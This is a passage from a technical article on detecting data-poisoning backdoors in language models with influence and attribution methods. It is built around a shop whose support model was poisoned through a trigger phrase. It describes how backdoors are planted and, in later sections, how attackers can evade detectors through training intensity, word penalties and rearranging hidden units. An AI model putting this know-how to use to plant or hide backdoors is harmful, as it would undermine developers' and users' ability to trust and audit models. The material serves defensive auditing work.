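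In a test on handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal should change the variance of an output but hardly affect its average. Retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could use such scores to find examples that make training results erratic.

They also dispute the conclusion that influence functions can't predict the effect of removing one example. In their view, the effect is often too small to measure against the noise of training. Suppose removing one email lowers the log-likelihood of a reply by 0.1 on average, while the standard deviation between runs is 1. The shop would need about 800 models trained with the email and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If removing all 20 refund records lowers the log-likelihood by 10, a few models of each kind would be enough.

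Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions in a new way that doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result of differentiating through training approaches the classical formula as training continues, except for movement along completely flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. This is less reassuring when a developer fine-tunes a model for only one or two passes, because training may stop long before the two methods agree.

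Some evidence suggests that randomness matters less than these results imply. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing attribution methods, reports the methods' accuracy on two small image classifiers, each trained with five seeds. Accuracy varied little for most methods, and the exceptions performed very badly anyway. However, a method can be equally accurate in every run and still select different examples each time. Two rankings could each have a correlation of 0.4 with the effects of retraining but put different emails at the top.

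The shop should therefore calculate the scores with several seeds if it wants to know which emails tend to produce the refund reply. To explain the particular model it gave its sister company, it needs scores for that model's training run.

### Records that have the same effect

Even an exact score for one record can mislead when other records have the same effect on the model. Suppose each pair of refund records halves the model's chance of answering normally when an email contains "amber lattice nine". With *k* refund records in the training data, the chance of the refund reply is then 1 − 2^(−*k*/2).

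| Refund records in the data | Chance of the refund reply | Fall if the shop removes one more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.04 points |
| 10 | 96.9% | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 75.0% | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3 points |
| 0 | 0% | – |

The separate effects of the 20 records, measured with all 20 in the data, add up to a 0.8-point fall in the chance, but removing all 20 together lowers it by 99.9 points.

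MAGIC would have the same problem. As Chen and colleagues explain, it uses a single derivative to predict the effect of removing any set of examples, by adding up the scores of the removed examples. In the refund example, it would predict a fall of less than one point.

Larger removals are harder to predict for other methods as well as for MAGIC. For a network trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line estimate rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups by replacing the loss on one example with the sum over the group:

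$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} L(z_i,\theta)$$

where *S* is the group, and ε is negative if its examples lose weight. The paper uses the full response to this change as its reference for judging straight-line estimates of group influence.

Basu and colleagues suggested measuring groups to get around the noise of retraining. For the shop, this means the effect of removing all 20 records is easy to measure but hard to predict from their scores. The shop could group emails with similar wording and retrain without one group at a time. It could also train models on random samples. A random fifth of the data would contain about four refund records, and removing one would lower the chance of the refund reply by about 10 points instead of 0.04.

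### When poison looks like an ordinary pattern

Suppose the shop's data also contains 20 honest emails in which customers wrote "arrived in pieces", and staff answered every one with "Refund approved in full". The model would learn this link the same way as the contractor's. Influence scores could correctly identify both sets of emails as causes of refund replies without showing which set was poisoned.

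Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is unavoidable without assumptions about the data or the attack, because nobody can otherwise distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. By a natural feature, they mean any property that some of the training inputs share. To demonstrate this, they paste hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats. The pictures look plausible and are correctly labeled, but a model trained on them is more likely to classify other things as cats when they wear hats. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball".

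Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind earlier ones.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different internal representations | An attacker who knows about the defence can avoid the difference |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The trigger may be an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones | Some poisoned examples have correct labels |
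| The patterns that the model needs occur in more examples than an attacker could plant | Many useful patterns are rare |

They propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when *k* of its training examples have that feature. For the refund records, *g*(*k*) could be the chance of the refund reply. The strength of the feature is

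$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A feature's strength is how much its effect, *g*, grows when one more training example contains it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. They argue that a successful backdoor has little effect with no poisoned examples and a large effect with all of them, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make an even better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

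To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another and scored each image by how often it appeared in such groups. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images and retrained.

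In one attack that poisoned 1.5% of the images, the removal raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Across all eight attacks tested, accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83% after the removal.

The method initially failed on one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more had no effect on the model's output, so the backdoor's strength was almost zero even though the backdoor worked very well. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check the method's assumption, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. With random samples of 30%, the AUC rose to 0.99. The defence worked on this attack once they used the smaller samples and removed 20% of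 the images. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned would need some other way to choose the sample size.

The assumption can also fail when the attacker wants only a small effect. A trigger that made the shop's model slightly more generous would be weaker than many legitimate patterns. If the data contains no poison, the method still removes 10% of it, including useful examples. An attacker who expects a defender to rely on influence scores may also be able to manipulate those scores, which *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found can be fragile.

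In the shop's data, the 20 emails about parcels that arrived in pieces could score as high as the contractor's. Khaddaj and colleagues could reply that the phrase in these emails is also a working trigger, because anyone who writes it may get a refund. That is a fair security point, but the shop may be happy to refund those customers. The scores can't show which of the two patterns the shop wanted the model to learn, so it has to read the emails and apply its own refund policy.

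## Testing a detector on planted poison and counting false alarms

The shop can review only the emails its search ranks highest. If none of them look poisoned, the data may be clean, or the search may be unable to find poison. To check whether the search works, the auditor can plant her own poison. She writes 20 emails that contain the phrase "copper window six", gives each the reply "Your parcel left today", and adds them to the training data for a test copy of the model. Then she runs the same search and counts how many of the 20 it finds.

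The planted emails are a positive control, since the auditor already knows the right answer. They are canaries that also test whether the search leads back to the record. Ines Harrow's record can serve both purposes, since the auditor can use the reply containing 7306 as the query and check how high the record ranks.

She should first check that the new phrase produces the parcel reply. Some of the backdoors in ToxScreen hardly worked, and a detector isn't wrong to miss a backdoor the model never learned.

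Suppose the search finds 18 of the 20 emails. If each were an independent test, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The uncertainty is larger than that because near-copies tend to be found or missed together. She would learn more from several phrases with different numbers of copies than from 200 copies of one phrase, although she may need separate test models to keep the planted records from affecting one another.

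She also needs harmless emails that resemble the poison. Without them, a search that only flags rare phrases would get a perfect score. She could add 20 emails that contain another odd phrase but have ordinary, correct replies, then count how many the search flags.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it gives | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the poison that the search flags | The number of clean examples flagged |
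| Precision | Share of the flagged examples that are poison | The poison that the search missed |
| AUC | Chance that a random poisoned example outranks a random clean one | How rare poison is |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over the ranking as recall rises | Which kinds of clean example rank too high |
| Retraining correlation | Agreement between predicted and actual effects of training on subsets | Failure on a small group of records |

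AUC can be very high even when a search is nearly useless. If 200 honest emails rank above all 20 poisoned refund records and the other 19,780 honest emails rank below them, the AUC is 0.99. The AUPRC is about 0.05, which better reflects that a reviewer has to read 200 honest emails before reaching any poison.

AUPRC depends on the share of bad examples, so scores from data sets with different shares aren't comparable. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave wrong labels to between 5% and 40% of the images in a training set. One version of TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.329 at 5% and 0.800 at 40%. A random ranking had 0.050 and 0.395, so TracIn's score was over six times the random score at 5% but only about twice the random score at 40%.

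The retraining correlation, which Ilyas and Engstrom used to test MAGIC, needs no planted poison. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that it takes hundreds of training runs. It may also be a poor test for backdoors, because a random half of the shop's emails would still contain about ten refund records, which might be enough for the backdoor to work almost perfectly in every model.

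### When poison is rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than true hits. If a share π of the examples is poisoned, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

A corpus of 100 million documents might contain 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. If a detector flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones, it will flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 445 will be correct. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

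| Pool | Poisoned examples | True hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million pretraining documents | 250 | 225 | About 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million documents from one suspect source | 250 | 225 | About 1,000 | 18% |
| The shop's 20,000 emails | 20 | 18 | About 20 | 47% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows, but precision rises because the smaller pools contain fewer clean examples for each poisoned one. The shop could read its 38 flagged emails in under an hour. To reach the same precision in the full corpus, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 400,000.

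Narrowing the pool helps only if the poison is in it. If somebody poisoned the public model before the shop downloaded it, searching the shop's emails won't find the cause. A second detector can also reduce false alarms. One that keeps 90% of the poison and 1% of the clean documents would raise the precision in the first row to about 17%, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The same documents may well mislead two influence methods.

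The same arithmetic applies to scanning finished models. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for poison triggered by a task, such as poison that makes a model insert a chosen name whenever it writes verse. They compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks, pick the three where their predictions differ most, and search the replies for a phrase that the base model never uses. They flag the fine-tuned model if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of its replies to a task.

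Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones, but their main clean set had 30 models. Even a detector that flagged none of 30 could have a false-alarm rate of almost 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no alarms. In a repository where one model in 1,000 is backdoored, if a scanner had 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 11 of every 12 models it flagged would be clean.

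### How attribution methods do on planted examples

In one test from *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues hid 66 to 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The queries were other unsafe prompts with unsafe answers. In a harder version, they added about 100 safe look-alikes, mostly harmful requests answered with refusals.

The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over three sources of unsafe text. A random ranking would score about 0.01. LESS compares the directions of compressed gradients, adjusted for how the optimiser scales each step. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation for the larger model.

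| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B with look-alikes | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of the gradients | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | – | – |

On the larger model, comparing representations beat every gradient method and took less computation. Once look-alikes were added, WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, did better still, with its score falling only from 0.827 to 0.817. A developer may not need attribution for text that is openly harmful, unlike the shop's refund reply.

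Scores also varied widely around the averages, depending on the source of the unsafe text. On Pythia-1B without look-alikes, LESS scored a perfect 1.000 for one source and 0.388 for another. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the first source was easy because its examples are highly structured, as is much planted poison.

The choice of query mattered even more. When the queries were unsafe replies written by Pythia-1B instead of the prepared unsafe answers, LESS's score on the easy source fell from 1.000 to 0.002, no better than chance. The shop's query is also a reply from its own model. It should work better than those replies because it matches the poisoned records word for word, but the auditor should test her planted emails with the same kind of query.

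Attribution did better at tracing false facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced the true answer in half the examples about each of 20 entities, for instance changing "Microsoft" to "Google". On Llama-3.1-8B, ranking examples by representations or by gradient cosines put about 63% of the responsible examples in the top 50, compared with 31% for a keyword search. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. It still gave the false answer to 20% of the queries after removals based on representations, but to 1% after removals based on gradient cosines. On Pythia-1B, the two methods were about equal.

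These retraining results need some caution, because the queries were prompts on which the original model gave the false answer every time. Some of those answers might have changed in any new training run, and the comparison doesn't include a run with randomly chosen examples removed.

### Poison and harmless triggers in the same data

Li and colleagues built the kind of control the shop's auditor needs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of them poisoned. Each poisoned question contained a label beginning "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and its reply ended with a wrong answer. Another 500 questions contained the same kind of note but had the label "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The trained model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new questions that contained both the "Review Set" label and the note.

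The training examples were ranked by influence, the top 500 were removed, and the model was retrained. Some rankings used influence on the whole reply, and others used influence on only the answer token, such as "B".

| Examples removed | AUPRC | Share of the poison removed | Share of the harmless triggers removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer token | 0.872 | 84% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
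| TracIn, whole reply | 0.481 | 50% | 3% | 56.3% |
| Similar representations | 0.492 | 49% | 21% | 56.8% |
| TRAK, answer token | 0.193 | 20% | 7% | 81.1% |
| LESS, whole reply | 0.091 | 11% | 9% | 62.0% |
| Random | 0.105 | 11% | 10% | 80.9% |
| All the poison | – | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| All the harmless triggers | – | 0% | 100% | 81.1% |

TracIn did much better when the query was the answer token. The explanations in the poisoned replies were genuine and only the answers were wrong, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal from the wrong answer. The answer-token search's score fell to 0.308 when the queries kept the wrong answer but lacked the trigger.

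TracIn on the whole reply and the search for similar representations had almost the same AUPRC, but the similarity search removed seven times as many harmless triggers. An auditor who reported only the AUPRC would miss that the similarity search was partly detecting the trigger phrase instead of the poison.

In the LESS row, the removed examples were hardly different from a random choice, yet average attack success fell by 19 percentage points. The three training runs varied widely, so the backdoor probably failed to form properly in at least one of them. Someone who retrained only once could have wrongly concluded that LESS had found the poison. In the first row, the attack stopped working with about 78 poisoned examples still in the data. The attack in Hammoudeh and Lowd's image poisoning test also stopped working with some poison left.

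The methods also ranked differently depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked on only 49% of questions, TracIn's AUPRC fell to 0.464, while the method based on similar representations reached 0.626.

### Does success carry over to real poison?

A detector that catches the poison an auditor knows how to make may still miss an attacker's, because the attacker can choose poison that the detector handles badly. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the attacker may not even need a new kind of trigger. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, and varied only how intensively they trained it on the poison.

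| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

The tests covered three detectors, two data sets and three types of trigger, which makes 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In one case, a detector caught every moderately trained model but none of the models trained aggressively or conservatively.

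Two of the detectors use gradients to search for a string that makes the model choose the attacker's label. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the gradients at nearby strings didn't point toward it. After conservative training, the search could approach the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, too high to look suspicious. The third detector is a classifier trained on the weights of other backdoored models, and aggressive training moved the model's weights far from any in the classifier's training examples.

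Yan and colleagues tested one small model that sorts text into two classes, and these detectors don't use influence scores. But influence scores have a similar weakness, because an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. The auditor should therefore vary the learning rate and training length as well as the trigger.

Other tests also show that catching an easy trigger is little evidence that a detector will catch a hard one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors on several backdoored language models. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, every method had an AUC above 0.94. On a harder backdoor, two methods that look for unusual internal representations did little better than chance, while the paper's own attribution-based method was almost perfect.

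In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to evade their own detectors, which compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Penalising the model for using the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid it from comparisons of weights, and no detector resisted both techniques.

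Recall can't be calculated on real data because nobody has a list of the bad examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) began with a labeled set of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by how well its gradient matched the gradients of harmful replies from a model trained on the insecure code. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

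The researchers then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% that best matched unsafe replies. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack and mostly kept their other abilities. This is evidence that the scores are useful on data nobody had deliberately poisoned, but it doesn't show how many of the roughly 188,000 removed examples did any harm. Most of the researchers also work for a company that specialises in data curation.

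I think an auditor learns more from failing to find planted poison than from finding it. If her search can't find 20 identical replies that she planted, she has little reason to trust it to find an attacker's. If it does find them, she has learned only that it works on that kind of poison, in that amount, with that training recipe.

### Checking a flagged email

The shop should begin with the checks that take the least work, such as reading the 38 flagged emails. It might find that 18 of them contain "amber lattice nine" and approve a refund that nobody requested. The other 20 might be honest mistakes or unusual complaints. Reading can't settle every case, because a poisoned reply may look reasonable.

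Next, the shop can check whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour. It can send the model 200 ordinary emails in three versions: unchanged, with "amber lattice nine" added, and with another rare phrase added in the same place. If the refund reply appears 3, 196 and 4 times respectively, the phrase is a working trigger. If the reply appears about equally often in the last two versions, the model may simply respond badly to odd text. The shop should also try the phrase on the public model it started from, in case the backdoor was already there.

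This test matters even when a detector puts the phrase at the top of its list. One method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ranked the true trigger first or second for some of their backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, which doesn't show that the phrase changed the model's answers.

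If the trigger works, the shop can search for the phrase, remove all 20 records and retrain, with the comparisons described earlier. It can also run the control from Petrowitsch and colleagues by keeping the 20 emails, replacing their replies with normal ones and retraining. If the refund replies stop here too, the pairing of phrase and reply caused them, not the phrase alone.

The shop should choose its search method, query and cut-off before it looks at the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. An honest auditor could do the same without meaning to, especially if she already suspects the contractor.
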